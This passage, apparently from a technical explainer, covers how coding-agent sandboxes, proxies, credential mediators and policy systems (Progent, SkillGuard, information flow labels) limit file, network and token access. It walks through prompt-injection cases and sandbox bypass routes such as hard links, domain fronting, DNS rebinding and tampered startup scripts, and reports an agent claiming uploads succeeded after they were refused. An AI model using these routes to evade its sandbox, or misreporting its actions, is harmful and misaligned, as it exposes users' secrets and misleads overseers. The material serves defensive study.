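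Protecting a file that doesn't exist yet takes an extra step, because there is nothing to attach the protection to. Without that step, a command could create the file and choose its contents. Codex blocks the first missing part of the path by mounting the null device, a special file that is always empty, in its place. Claude Code keeps an empty read-only placeholder there while the command runs and removes it afterwards.

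On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the system. The harness supplies a profile of permitted files and connections, and the kernel enforces it on the command and its child processes. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex does not run the command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy.

All these mechanisms share a kernel with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in that kernel could let a process escape. NVIDIA recommends running agents in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. The delay this adds is often small compared with the time the language model takes to respond.

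### How a proxy limits the network

The kernel handles connections by address and port, not by website. A Landlock rule can permit the port used for encrypted web traffic, but it can't limit that traffic to one site. Harnesses therefore apply rules about hosts in a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. In Claude Code, this works as follows:

1. On Linux, the sandboxed command runs in a network namespace with no connection to the user's network. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
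2. The proxy runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. Claude Code sets environment variables that tell programs how to reach it.
3. A program that wants to reach a website connects to the proxy and gives the name of the host.
4. The proxy compares the name with its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is on neither list, the user may have to decide.
5. For an allowed host, the proxy looks up the address, opens the connection and passes data in both directions.

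The sandbox's only route to the network is through the proxy, so a program that ignores the proxy environment variables can't bypass it and fails to connect. Most database drivers fail this way, even when the host is on the allowed list, and so does any program that uses a protocol other than TCP.

Codex has separate switches for network access and the proxy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that turning on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted access. A developer who sets up a list of permitted domains therefore has to check that the proxy is on.

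### What the products permit by default

The table summarises the two vendors' documentation from June to October 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Files that commands can read | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| Files that commands can write | Working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Workspace, including temporary folders |
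| Read-only exceptions in the project | Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, some Git and editor files | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders |
| Network | No hosts allowed in advance | Off |
| Outside the sandbox | Built-in file and web tools, local tool servers, hooks | Tool servers, app connectors, browser control |

Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments, such as after each edit. In Claude Code, they run with the user's full access, so the sandbox stops commands from editing the files that define them. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends containers and virtual machines for enclosing the whole Claude Code process, which also brings the file tools and hooks inside the boundary.

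By default, both sandboxes are weakest at restricting reads. Neither protects the login key or the `.env` files from the earlier example until somebody adds a rule, and Anthropic states that Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. This is probably for convenience, since programs read libraries and settings from all over the machine, and a developer would otherwise have to find out which files each program needs.

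Users can make the rules stricter. One Claude Code setting blocks sandboxed commands from reading the home folder and other places that hold user files, except for the working folders. Codex permission profiles, still in beta, can deny access to everything except the project and a minimal set of system files.

A Codex profile can also deny access to every file whose name ends in `.env`. On Linux, though, Codex has to turn that pattern into a list of actual files before the sandbox starts, and the sandbox enforces the rule only on those files. The user may have to limit how many folders deep Codex searches, and the list wouldn't include matching files below that depth or any that appear while the command is running.

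Sandboxes also allow exceptions for commands that don't work inside them. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, such as when a required program is missing, it runs commands without one unless the user has told it to stop. A matching allow rule also lets Claude rerun a failed command outside the sandbox without a prompt. In Codex, an allow rule can similarly switch the sandbox off.

Claude Code also has a list of commands that always run outside the sandbox. The entries are text rules, but they fail more safely than a denylist because a command that matches no entry stays in the sandbox. However, as with other approved commands, if an entry permits a script in the project folder, the agent can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access.

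Organisations can enforce some of these settings centrally. The University of Vermont notes that users cannot override an administrator's deny rule for the built-in tools, but they can expand the sandbox's read access for shell commands. Anthropic offers a separate setting that stops users from expanding that access.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

According to Anthropic's documentation, an agent needs both network and file limits. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could read a login key and send it out. Without file limits, it could tamper with the system to gain network access.

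In the second case, the agent's command has no network access but changes a file that other programs trust, such as the script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. When the user later opens a terminal, the altered script runs with the user's normal access. The sandbox has not failed, because it covers only the agent's command and any processes that command starts, and the new terminal is not one of them.

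NVIDIA's security team therefore treats three controls as mandatory: limits on network connections, a block on writing outside the project, and a block on writing to configuration files anywhere. The third is necessary because a project folder often contains settings that a harness or code editor later acts on outside the sandbox. Both products protect some of these files, as the table shows. The products can't protect all of a project's code this way, because the agent's job is to edit it. If the user then runs a program the agent has changed, that program runs with the user's rights.

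File and host limits also have to cover the same tools. In Claude Code, the list of allowed domains restricts shell commands but not the built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows its own permission rules. If a sandboxed command prints a secret, the secret enters the conversation, and the model can pass it to the fetch tool. Even with limits on both files and hosts, the agent can still send anything it can read to the hosts it is allowed to use.

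### Which name identifies a file?

People write rules with names, but the kernel works with inodes, and the two don't correspond one to one. Three ordinary operations separate them.

A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file. When a process opens the link, the kernel normally opens the file at that path instead. If that file is moved, the link no longer works.

A hard link is a second name for the same inode. The two names have equal status, and the file remains until someone deletes both. Some package managers save disk space by hard-linking shared files into each project, so an edit inside one project can change a file outside it.

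Renaming a file, or moving it within the same disk, changes its name but keeps its inode. But many text editors save a file by writing the new version to a new inode and then giving it the old name.

AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security modules, identify files differently. AppArmor's rules name paths, so a person can tell from a rule which files it covers. SELinux stores a label with each inode, and its rules specify which labels a program may use. A file keeps its label when somebody renames it, but a new file created by an editor gets its own label, usually based on the folder. Somebody also has to label the files correctly first, which is a lot of work for a developer who only wants to protect a few files from an agent.

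Landlock is harder to classify because a rule is tied to a particular folder, but whether it covers a file depends on the file's path. Salaün writes that Landlock's rights belong to an inode "and what can be accessed through it", which sounds like SELinux. In practice, a developer grants access to a folder, and the grant covers whatever a process reaches through it.

### One protected file under two names

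Suppose the agent must not read the secret file `keys/deploy`, but the same file has a second name, `project/notes`, in a folder that the agent may read. The first two columns of results show what happens when a process opens `project/notes`. The last column shows what happens when a process opens `keys/deploy` after somebody has saved a new version of the secret there with a new inode.

| Design | Second name is a symbolic link | Second name is an existing hard link | New version under the old name |
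|---|---|---|---|
| Text rule against the old name | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Harness checks the path but doesn't follow links | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Path rule in the kernel (AppArmor) | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Bubblewrap hides the old path | Refused | Allowed | Refused once a new sandbox starts |
| Landlock permits only the project | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Label on the file (SELinux) | Refused | Refused | Depends on the new label |
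| Agent has its own user account | Refused | Refused | Depends on the new permissions |

Symbolic links don't bypass designs that apply their rules after the kernel has resolved the path. If `project/notes` links to `keys/deploy`, the rule for `keys/deploy` applies.

Hard links defeat all the designs that rely on paths, because `project/notes` is a real path to the file. Moving the secret into the project folder has the same result. Landlock's rules refer to inodes, but it also allows the access because its grant applies to the project folder and the process reached the file through that folder.

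The agent usually can't create the hard link itself, so the risk is smaller than it looks from the table. Linux doesn't allow hard links between separately mounted folders, so a command under bubblewrap can't link a file from the read-only part of the tree into a writable project folder. Landlock blocks links and moves that would give a file more permissive rules than it had. The link would have to exist already, or a tool outside the sandbox would have to make it.

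The method in the last row is old but works surprisingly well. A file's ordinary permissions are part of its inode, so they apply whichever name is used to open it. An agent with a separate account can't undo them, whereas one running under the user's own account usually can. NVIDIA recommends this method where possible, and the strongest version of Codex's Windows sandbox uses dedicated accounts with few privileges. Sharing a project between two accounts takes some setup, which probably explains why few developers do it.

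A path rule in the kernel is probably the best guard against everyday mistakes. It keeps working when programs replace files, which they do all the time. A hard link can give a file a second path that the rule doesn't cover, but secret files rarely have hard links. An organisation worried about deliberate attacks has more reason to use labels or separate accounts.

The path in a rule can also contain a symbolic link. Some developers keep their settings in one folder and link to it from the places where programs look for them. On macOS, if a path that Claude Code's sandbox denies passes through such a link, the sandbox denies the real location too. For protected folders in Codex on Linux, OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* similarly applies the restriction to the folder that the link leads to.

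### Between the check and the use

A monitor can approve a file by name, but the program will open a different file if the name starts referring to something else after the check. The check is reliable only if nobody can change what the name refers to before the program uses it, or if the monitor checks the same file that the program receives.

Garfinkel encountered this problem, and several others, while building Janus. A kernel module paused each sensitive system call while a program outside the kernel decided whether to allow it. To decide, that program had to work out which file a path referred to. Its first version did this on its own and got it wrong, because the same path can refer to different files in two processes with different current or root folders. Garfinkel moved this step into the kernel, where the same code that would open the file also resolved the path.

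Another error in Janus involved network connections. Janus kept its own record of each connection's type but did not account for a system call that makes one descriptor refer to another's connection. The record could then be wrong, and Janus would approve something its policy prohibited. Experienced Unix programmers wrote the code and several other people read it, but nobody noticed the error until a rewrite years later. Garfinkel advises against copying the operating system's state or logic wherever this can be avoided. Today's command checkers go against that advice by parsing shell commands with their own parsers.

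In 2007, Watson showed in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* that attackers could exploit the gap between checking a call and carrying it out in practice. A system call wrapper is code that inspects a call before the kernel carries it out. The wrapper and the kernel each read the file path from the process's own memory. If another part of the program changes that memory between the two reads, the wrapper approves one file and the kernel opens another. Watson demonstrated attacks on three wrapper systems, GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG, that could give a program extra privileges or keep its real actions out of the logs.

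Landlock, AppArmor and SELinux avoid this race because the kernel copies the path only once, finds the file and then runs the check on what it found. This is a better reason to trust them than their being part of the kernel, since Watson's wrappers also intercepted system calls.

Coding agents can bring the problem back when the harness checks a path in one step and opens the file in another. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, list such races among the classical faults that agents speed up. They argue that a harness should enforce its rules where the system resolves paths and opens connections, because the description of a tool call is too far from the actual access. Sandboxes can also have a small gap if their rules are fixed when a command starts. For example, if a link appears in place of one of Claude Code's protected settings files,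 the sandbox doesn't protect the link's target until the next command.

### What identifies a host?

Hosts have the same problem as files, since the name in a rule is not the machine that receives the data. A rule could identify a host by its domain name, IP address or server certificate.

Both products identify hosts by domain name, which is the natural choice for people, but the proxy gets the name from the program making the connection. Claude Code's proxy doesn't look inside encrypted connections by default, so it can't check whether the program then requests a different site. Anthropic warns that this may let code reach hosts that aren't on the list through domain fronting, which works when one provider serves both the permitted site and the other one.

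IP addresses identify machines more directly than names do, but they work poorly as allowlists because a large hosting company may serve thousands of unrelated sites from one address, and a site can change its address at any time. They are more useful for preventing a harmless-looking name from leading back into the user's own network. After a name passes Claude Code's allowlist, the proxy looks up its addresses and refuses the connection if all of them are local. Local addresses include those of the user's own machine and a special address from which cloud servers can obtain credentials. Versions before 2.1.284 connected to whatever address the lookup returned. Claude Code still permits an allowed name that leads to another machine on a private network, while Codex blocks such names by default.

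The lookup creates another gap between check and use. In an attack known as DNS rebinding, whoever controls a domain can give a public address when the proxy checks it and a private one when the connection is made. OpenAI describes Codex's protection as "best-effort" and says that complete prevention would require connecting to the address that was checked, which Hegelich and colleagues recommend. This is similar to checking a file after the kernel has found it.

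A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain name. A server that can prove it has the key is entitled to use the name, whatever the server's address. The certificate doesn't show which page or account the program requests once connected. For stronger guarantees, Anthropic suggests a custom proxy that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts the traffic. Programs in the sandbox must then trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read everything they send, including passwords.

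Even a correctly identified host may contact other machines. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a tool for running code in isolation, that could let data reach an attacker's server through the way an approved server handles certificates.

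## How can an agent use a credential it never holds?

An agent can push code to GitHub without holding the user's GitHub token, the secret string that proves who is making a request. A separate program outside the sandbox checks each request and adds the token before forwarding the request to GitHub, so no command inside the sandbox can print the token or send it elsewhere. Identifying files and hosts correctly doesn't provide this protection, because a program with broad rights can still be made to use those rights on someone else's behalf.

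### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler there kept statistics in a file in its own folder, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that folder. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

The company's billing records were in the same folder. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the records.

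The operating system correctly identified the file and applied its rule. The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the system checked only the compiler's permissions.

Hardy goes through the obvious fixes. The compiler couldn't refuse files in other folders, because users had good reasons to name them. It couldn't refuse files in its own folder either, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever anyone added a sensitive file. The staff eventually added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own rights and the user's, but some programs needed more than two sets of rights. The conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down.

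Hardy concludes that the compiler was a confused deputy: it acted for two parties and could not express whose authority it meant to use for each file. A coding agent that reads untrusted text while holding its user's rights is in a similar position:

| Hardy's case | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Compiler | Agent |
| User who names the billing file | Author of a web page or bug report that the agent reads |
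| Permission to write in the compiler's folder | User's GitHub token |
| Statistics file | Repository the user wants changed |
| Billing file | User's other repositories |

The agent's position is worse in one respect, because Hardy's user could supply only a file name, while an attacker using prompt injection can also change what the agent is trying to do.

### References that carry rights

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants the right to use it. The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

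Earlier, the pair (x, k) stood for a use k of an object x. A capability can be written as (x, K), where K is the set of permitted uses. Its holder can pass it to another program, or first make a weaker version

(x, K′) with K′ ⊆ K

but cannot add a use that K lacks.

In a capability system, the compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and each user would pass it another for the debugging file. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't pass one to the compiler. The compiler would no longer need file names, so it couldn't treat a name as permission.

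*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares capabilities with access control lists. A system can store Lampson's access matrix by column, as a list for each file of who may use it, or by row, as a list of capabilities for each program. Because both layouts hold the same entries, many people concluded that the two designs were equivalent.

Miller and colleagues disagree, because the designs work differently when programs run. With access lists, a program supplies a name and the system looks for a permission that fits. They call this ambient authority, which a program uses without selecting it. With capabilities, a program chooses the object and the authority in a single act. Access lists also tend to name user accounts, because processes change too often to list easily. Every program a user starts then has the same rights, whereas a capability system can give each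 running program its own.

Capabilities don't prevent every confusion. Miller and colleagues note that a program must still keep track of what each one is for. Ordinary code can do this reliably, but an agent that holds capabilities for two repositories may use the wrong one because of something it has read. It is therefore safer to give the agent only one of them.

### Can anyone take a capability back?

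Miller and colleagues show how to revoke the access a capability gives, though they accept critics' objection that nobody can revoke the capability itself once a program has it. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a file. She gives him a capability for a small forwarding program, which passes his requests on to the file. When she tells the forwarder to stop, Bob keeps his capability, but it no longer works for him or for anyone he has passed it to.

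A second objection was that capabilities spread without control. In 1984, Boebert described a system with a secret and a public level. Secret programs may read public memory but must not write to it. A public program puts its own write capability for public memory into that memory. A secret program reads the capability and can then use it to copy secrets into public memory.

The argument works only if permission to read data includes permission to read capabilities. Most capability systems store and control data and capabilities separately, which blocks the attack. These systems also let a program pass a capability only to programs it can already reach, so a group of programs with no connection to the outside can't leak one.

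Some readers thought the paper made its case too easily. Jerry Leichter, whom Frantz (2015) quotes on a cryptography mailing list, called it "a nice piece of work" but said it cheats a bit by answering complaints with extensions to the capability model. Gutmann (2015) wrote on the same list that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" any number of myths, whether or not the solutions work in practice.

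Leichter's complaint is weak on revocation, because Redell described forwarders in 1974 and the capability systems KeyKOS and EROS later used them. Miller and Shapiro explain in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed proofs against capabilities considered only how access rights were arranged and ignored what a program such as a forwarder does with its rights. Gutmann's point is stronger, since capabilities remained largely confined to research systems while developers worked on Unix and Windows.

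### Capsicum's capabilities for Unix

Watson, Anderson and colleagues, in *Capsicum* (2010), brought capabilities to FreeBSD, a widely used Unix system. They built on the file descriptors that Unix programs already use for open files. An ordinary descriptor is already hard to forge and easy to pass on, but it carries very broad rights. Even a descriptor opened only for reading lets a program change the file's permissions. A program can use Capsicum as follows:

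1. It opens the files and folders it will need, while it still has the user's normal rights.
2. It wraps each descriptor in a capability that permits only some of about 60 kinds of operation. Wrapping a capability again can only remove rights.
3. It enters capability mode, which it can't leave and which its child processes inherit. It can no longer open a file by its full path.
4. It works with the capabilities it holds. A capability for a folder also lets it open files below that folder, and other processes can send it more capabilities while it runs.

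The kernel checks these rights in the function that turns a descriptor number into an open file, so it checks every operation on a descriptor. The changes to existing programs can be small. Sandboxing tcpdump, a network monitoring tool with a history of security flaws, took about ten lines of code, and sandboxing the Chromium web browser took about 100.

Hardy warned that systems that add capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes suffer the disadvantages of both. Watson and colleagues accepted a mixed design so that developers could adopt it one program at a time. But developers still have to adapt each program, and the usual Unix ways of starting another program don't work in capability mode. A coding agent's shell routinely starts unmodified programs, which probably explains why the sandboxes around such agents rely on paths instead.

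### A token in the environment

Credentials are easier to handle this way because an agent uses them for only a few kinds of request to a few services. But the usual method is to put the token in an environment variable, which programs inherit from the shell.

Anyone who learns a GitHub token can use it from any machine until it expires or the user cancels it. Gong, a critic of capabilities, described a capability as "just a bit string" that can spread without detection. That description is accurate for a GitHub token but wrong for Capsicum, where the kernel keeps track of capabilities.

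Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* states that any command Claude runs in a cloud session can read the session's environment variables. It advises users not to store credentials in them, since the service has no dedicated store for secrets. *Authenticate with forges*, a guide to another sandbox for Claude, describes keeping the GitHub login inside the sandbox and warns that a compromised session can reach it. To limit the damage, it recommends a token that can write to only one repository and expires within 7 to 30 days.

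### A mediator that adds the token

Claude Code on the web, which runs sessions on remote machines, keeps the token out of the session's machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes what happens when the agent pushes code:

1. Git, running inside the sandbox, contacts a proxy and identifies itself with a credential made for this purpose.
2. The proxy verifies that credential and checks the contents of the request, including which branch the push would change.
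3. If the request is acceptable, the proxy attaches the user's real token and sends the request to GitHub.

The proxy allows pushes only to the session's current working branch, and GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session. Programs that read a token from the usual environment variables get a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential on requests to GitHub.

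The proxy works like the forwarder that Alice gave Bob, with checks added. The agent can use GitHub through it but has no token to pass on.

The table compares this with two kinds of token in the environment, assuming that each token allows writes and that GitHub's rules for the branch don't block them.

| What a prompt injection asks for | Token for all repositories | Token for one repository | Proxy outside the sandbox |
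|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the user's token for later use | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Change a repository unrelated to the task | Possible | Impossible | Impossible unless attached to the session |
| Push to the main branch | Possible | Possible | Impossible unless the session is working on it |
| Push harmful code to the working branch | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The first row matters most because a stolen token still works after the session ends and outside the sandbox's limits. A narrow token reduces what the thief can do with it. With the proxy, an attacker has to act through the agent while the session is running.

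None of the three stops harmful code from reaching the working branch, since the agent's job includes pushing there. Somebody has to review the code before merging it. The push may also start automated jobs that run with their own credentials. *Authenticate with forges* advises against giving the token permission to edit those jobs unless Claude needs it.

The proxy is also a deputy, because it holds the user's full token and acts on requests from a sandbox that an attacker may control. It is much harder to confuse than the agent, since it follows fixed rules and doesn't interpret text as instructions. But it has to parse each Git request the same way GitHub will. If it misidentified the branch a push would change, it could approve a push to the wrong branch, just as a command checker can misread what the shell will run.

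Other vendors restrict access to GitHub differently. A proxy in NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* allows requests that read from GitHub's interface and refuses those that write. In Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the agent has only the repository access that both the user's own permissions and those granted to Mistral's app allow.

This arrangement works only for services that have a mediator. Anthropic's proxy handles GitHub, but a user whose tests need a database password still has to put it where commands can read it. A GitHub token that a user sets by hand is not protected either, because it enters the session's machine unchanged. In *Claude Code on the web*, Anthropic promises to keep GitHub credentials out of the machine only in environments it hosts, not in those an organisation runs itself.

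### Progent's rules for each task

A proxy applies similar limits to every session, whatever the user asked for. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) try to fit the agent's rights to the task. A Progent rule names a tool, such as one for sending messages, and sets conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient. Progent checks rules that forbid a call before those that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule covers.

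In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. A language model uses this request to write the first policy, which permits only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes to permit reading email and sending Slack messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits the recipient to that name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the attempt because no rule permits sending email.

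The policy-writing model also reads untrusted text, so an attacker might persuade it to add a permission. Progent therefore compares each new policy P′ with the current policy P. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that P allows. The change is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true together, looks for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If there is none, Progent applies the change automatically. An expansion needs approval, so the agent's rights can only shrink between approvals.

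Shi and colleagues tested this with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks that contain planted text meant to redirect the agent.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy kept unchanged | 2.5% |
| Every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Progent's headline result of 1.0% comes from a setting that approves every expansion, so the solver's check contributed nothing to it. The low rate shows that the model usually wrote sensible policies, even after reading the planted text. Refusing every expansion, which relies on the check, gave a slightly lower rate. The 0% result assumes a reviewer who never grants unlimited use of a sensitive tool and always rejects a malicious address. Real reviewers will make mistakes, but they would have few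 requests to consider, because only 6% of policy changes were expansions.

In an independent test of Progent with hand-written policies, *Bounded Agents* (2026) also observed no successful attacks. The benefit is smaller with newer models, which often resist AgentDojo's attacks without help. Two models from 2026 resisted all 20 banking attacks in *aiAuthZ* (2026) with no defence. However, *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks against a recent model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 13.2% of those in banking succeeded.

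AgentDojo's tools have arguments with a clear meaning, such as the recipient of a payment. A shell tool's only important argument is the text of the command, so a Progent rule for it would have the usual gaps of rules that match text. The AgentDojo results are therefore good evidence that Progent works for narrow tools, but they don't show that it could control a coding agent's shell.

### SkillGuard's permission entries

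*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) grants permissions to skills instead of tasks. A skill is a reusable package of instructions and scripts, for example for editing Word documents. Each skill comes with a manifest, a list of the permissions it needs. Each entry specifies a kind of action, such as reading files or sending data to the web, and whether to allow it, refuse it or ask the user. An entry can also limit where the action is allowed, for example only in the project folder.

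For shell commands, SkillGuard uses another language model to predict which permissions the command and its scripts will need, then compares the prediction with the manifest. Like the checkers discussed earlier, it bases this prediction on text.

The researchers tested SkillGuard on 50 tasks in each of three products, and each task had two versions of a malicious instruction hidden in the skill. With SkillGuard, successful attacks fell from 108 of 300 to 58. They fell from 36 of 100 to 10 in Codex CLI, from 67 to 45 in Gemini CLI, and from 5 to 3 in Claude Code. Legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 108 of 124 to 100, and all eight losses were in Codex CLI.

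Many of the remaining attacks needed only the permissions in the manifest. In one, the planted text contained an instruction to forward every email in the inbox to an outside address. The manifest already permitted this because the skill normally sent email.

Pan and colleagues suggest limiting network permissions to particular domains. That would stop a skill from contacting an unknown server but not from forwarding email, because the unwanted messages go through the same email service as the wanted ones. A rule restricting recipients, which Progent can express, would come closer to preventing that.

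### Who decides how broad a grant is?

In normal use, a skill's author would write its manifest. The author knows what the skill does but may also be the attacker, who could declare every permission a malicious skill needs. In the test, two of the researchers wrote the manifests from the harmless version of each skill, so the results apply only if the manifest is written honestly. On the other hand, the test approved every permission request that a manifest had declared, and a careful user would refuse some of them.

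Progent's policies come from a model that works for the user, which avoids this conflict of interest. An organisation can add fixed rules that the model can't override. But the model can only make a policy as narrow as the request allows. A request to pay a named person a stated amount justifies few permissions, while a request to do whatever an email asks could justify almost any. *AutoDojo* tested undefended agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that attacks on banking tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action open, compared with 13.9% when the user specified it fully.

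Narrow grants also block actions the user wants. The gateway tested in *aiAuthZ* used a strict allowlist, and the share of banking tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%. The gateway blocked a legitimate first payment because the new payee wasn't on the allowlist yet.

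## What happens when protected data is copied or sent to a permitted host?

A rule on a file no longer covers the file's contents once a program has read them. If an agent is allowed to read a customer list, it can run a command that copies the names into a new file, which the rule doesn't cover. Rules on hosts have a similar gap, because the agent can send a permitted host anything it can read.

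Blocking the agent from reading protected data would close both gaps, but the agent often needs that data to do its work. Tests may need a database password, and a script that checks an inventory has to read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a sandbox controls only whether an agent can get at information, so something else has to limit how the agent uses it. The paper analyses eleven published attacks on agents and classifies all of them as involving an insecure flow of information.

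Developers already write such limits in plain English. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular projects keep for their agents. One example is "Data read from .env must not reach the network." About 16% of the rules depended on the order of events or the history of some data, and 81% of the projects had at least one such rule. A check that considers each access separately can't enforce the `.env` rule if the agent is allowed to both read the file and use the network.

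### An approved request with a secret in it

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested this gap with small programming tasks. Some tasks required the agent to send a report to an approved service. In the attack versions, planted text steered the agent towards sending a secret, contacting an unapproved service or changing a protected file. The agent was allowed to read the secret, since agents have good reasons to read configuration files, but not to send it anywhere.

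The researchers compared five configurations:

1. No controls.
2. A filter on proposed tool calls, which checked where a request would go but not what it contained.
3. A sandbox with no network access, in which protected files were read-only.
4. The filter and the sandbox together, with a mediator outside the sandbox that sent the requests the filter had approved.
5. The same as the fourth, except that the mediator refused any request containing a complete line from a sensitive file.

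Each run used a new random string as the secret. Two local servers recorded everything they received, and the researchers compared the project's files before and after. They didn't rely on the controls' own logs, because a log can record a refusal even when the data got out another way.

The first set had 7 attack tasks and 4 harmless ones, and the larger set had 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless ones. Each task was run twice in each of five configurations, for a total of 110 runs on the first set and 300 on the larger one.

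| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first set | Harmless runs completed, first set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Harmless runs completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Filter | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Filter, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
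| The same, with a check on contents | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, but every harmless run that had to send something failed. The mediator made those uploads work again, but it also delivered the secret in six attack runs because the filter had approved the destination. Singh and Srinivasa summarise the problem as "destination authorization is not payload authorization". A mediator that keeps a credential away from the agent has the same weakness if it checks only where requests go.

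The check on contents stopped four of those six disclosures. The other two came from repeated runs of one task, in which the secret arrived in a form the check didn't recognise. In a separate study of 72 runs, the check also missed disguised secrets, and the researchers' own detector missed three disclosures that they found only by decoding the received data afterwards. Searching for known secrets can therefore mislead researchers as well as users into thinking that nothing leaked.

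These numbers are a poor guide to how often real agents leak data. Singh and Srinivasa used a single open-weight model on a local machine, wrote the tasks and attacks themselves, and didn't let an attacker adapt to the controls. The sandbox's result was 6 of 8 because one upload task failed twice. Half of the attack runs in the first set did no harm even without controls, so the sandbox had only about seven harmful runs to prevent. But a single secret delivered to an approved host shows that approving the host doesn't make the contents safe to send.

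### Stricter checks on what leaves

The 72-run study also tested a rule under which the harness refused all further web requests and shell commands once the agent had read a listed sensitive file. This resembles Schneider's rule against sending any message after reading a file. None of the six attack runs did harm, but the rule also blocked all ten harmless requests and commands that the agent attempted after a sensitive read.

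Another option is an allowlist of contents. In a further experiment, the mediator accepted only four exact messages. It blocked both attack runs but also both harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a different notation. After each of the four refusals, the agent reported that the upload had succeeded. A revised rule that accepted several ways of writing a line break let both harmless uploads through and still blocked both attacks.

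The allowlist worked because the report was one fixed public message. Nobody could list the permitted contents of a bug report or a code change in advance. For those, a monitor needs information about where the contents came from.

### Labels that follow the data

Information flow control attaches a label to data and restricts where data with that label may go. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), set out the mathematics. Her model has a set of security classes, such as Public and Secret, and two ways of relating them:

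- A → B means that information in class A may flow into an object of class B.
- A ⊕ B, the join of A and B, is the class of anything computed from both.

If a program computes a value from the objects a₁ to aₙ and writes it to b, the flow is secure only if

class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b)

In the simplest case, data can flow from Public to Secret but not from Secret to Public, and the join of Public and Secret is Secret. A report that combines a public template with a secret file is therefore secret and can't go to a public place.

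Classes can also be sets. In one of Denning's examples, a database holds medical, financial and criminal records. A summary of medical and financial records belongs to the class {medical, financial}. It may flow into an object cleared for those two or for all three, but not into one cleared only for medical records.

The flow relation has to be transitive: if data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. A monitor can then check each step separately, because no chain of permitted steps can produce a forbidden flow. Ordinary access rules lack this property. They may permit an agent to read an inventory, write a report and upload the report, even though these steps together can put the inventory on the internet.

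When data would flow into an object with a lower class, the monitor can refuse the flow or raise the object's class. Refusing makes sense for a public website, whose audience won't change. For a temporary file, raising the class is usually more convenient.

The same mathematics can protect an agent from bad instructions. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give data a confidentiality label and an integrity label, which is either Trusted or Untrusted. The rules prohibit secret data from flowing to the public and untrusted data from influencing decisions about consequential actions.

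### The same upload, allowed and then refused

*Tether* also keeps labels on files. It runs each shell command in a disposable layer and infers the command's actions from system calls. If the policy permits those actions, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

In the paper's example, the user wants an agent to check a sensitive inventory on the local machine and send routine reports to GitHub. The inventory has the label Sensitive and every other file has the label Public. A rule permits an upload only if the file's label is Public. The agent then proposes three commands:

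| Command | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
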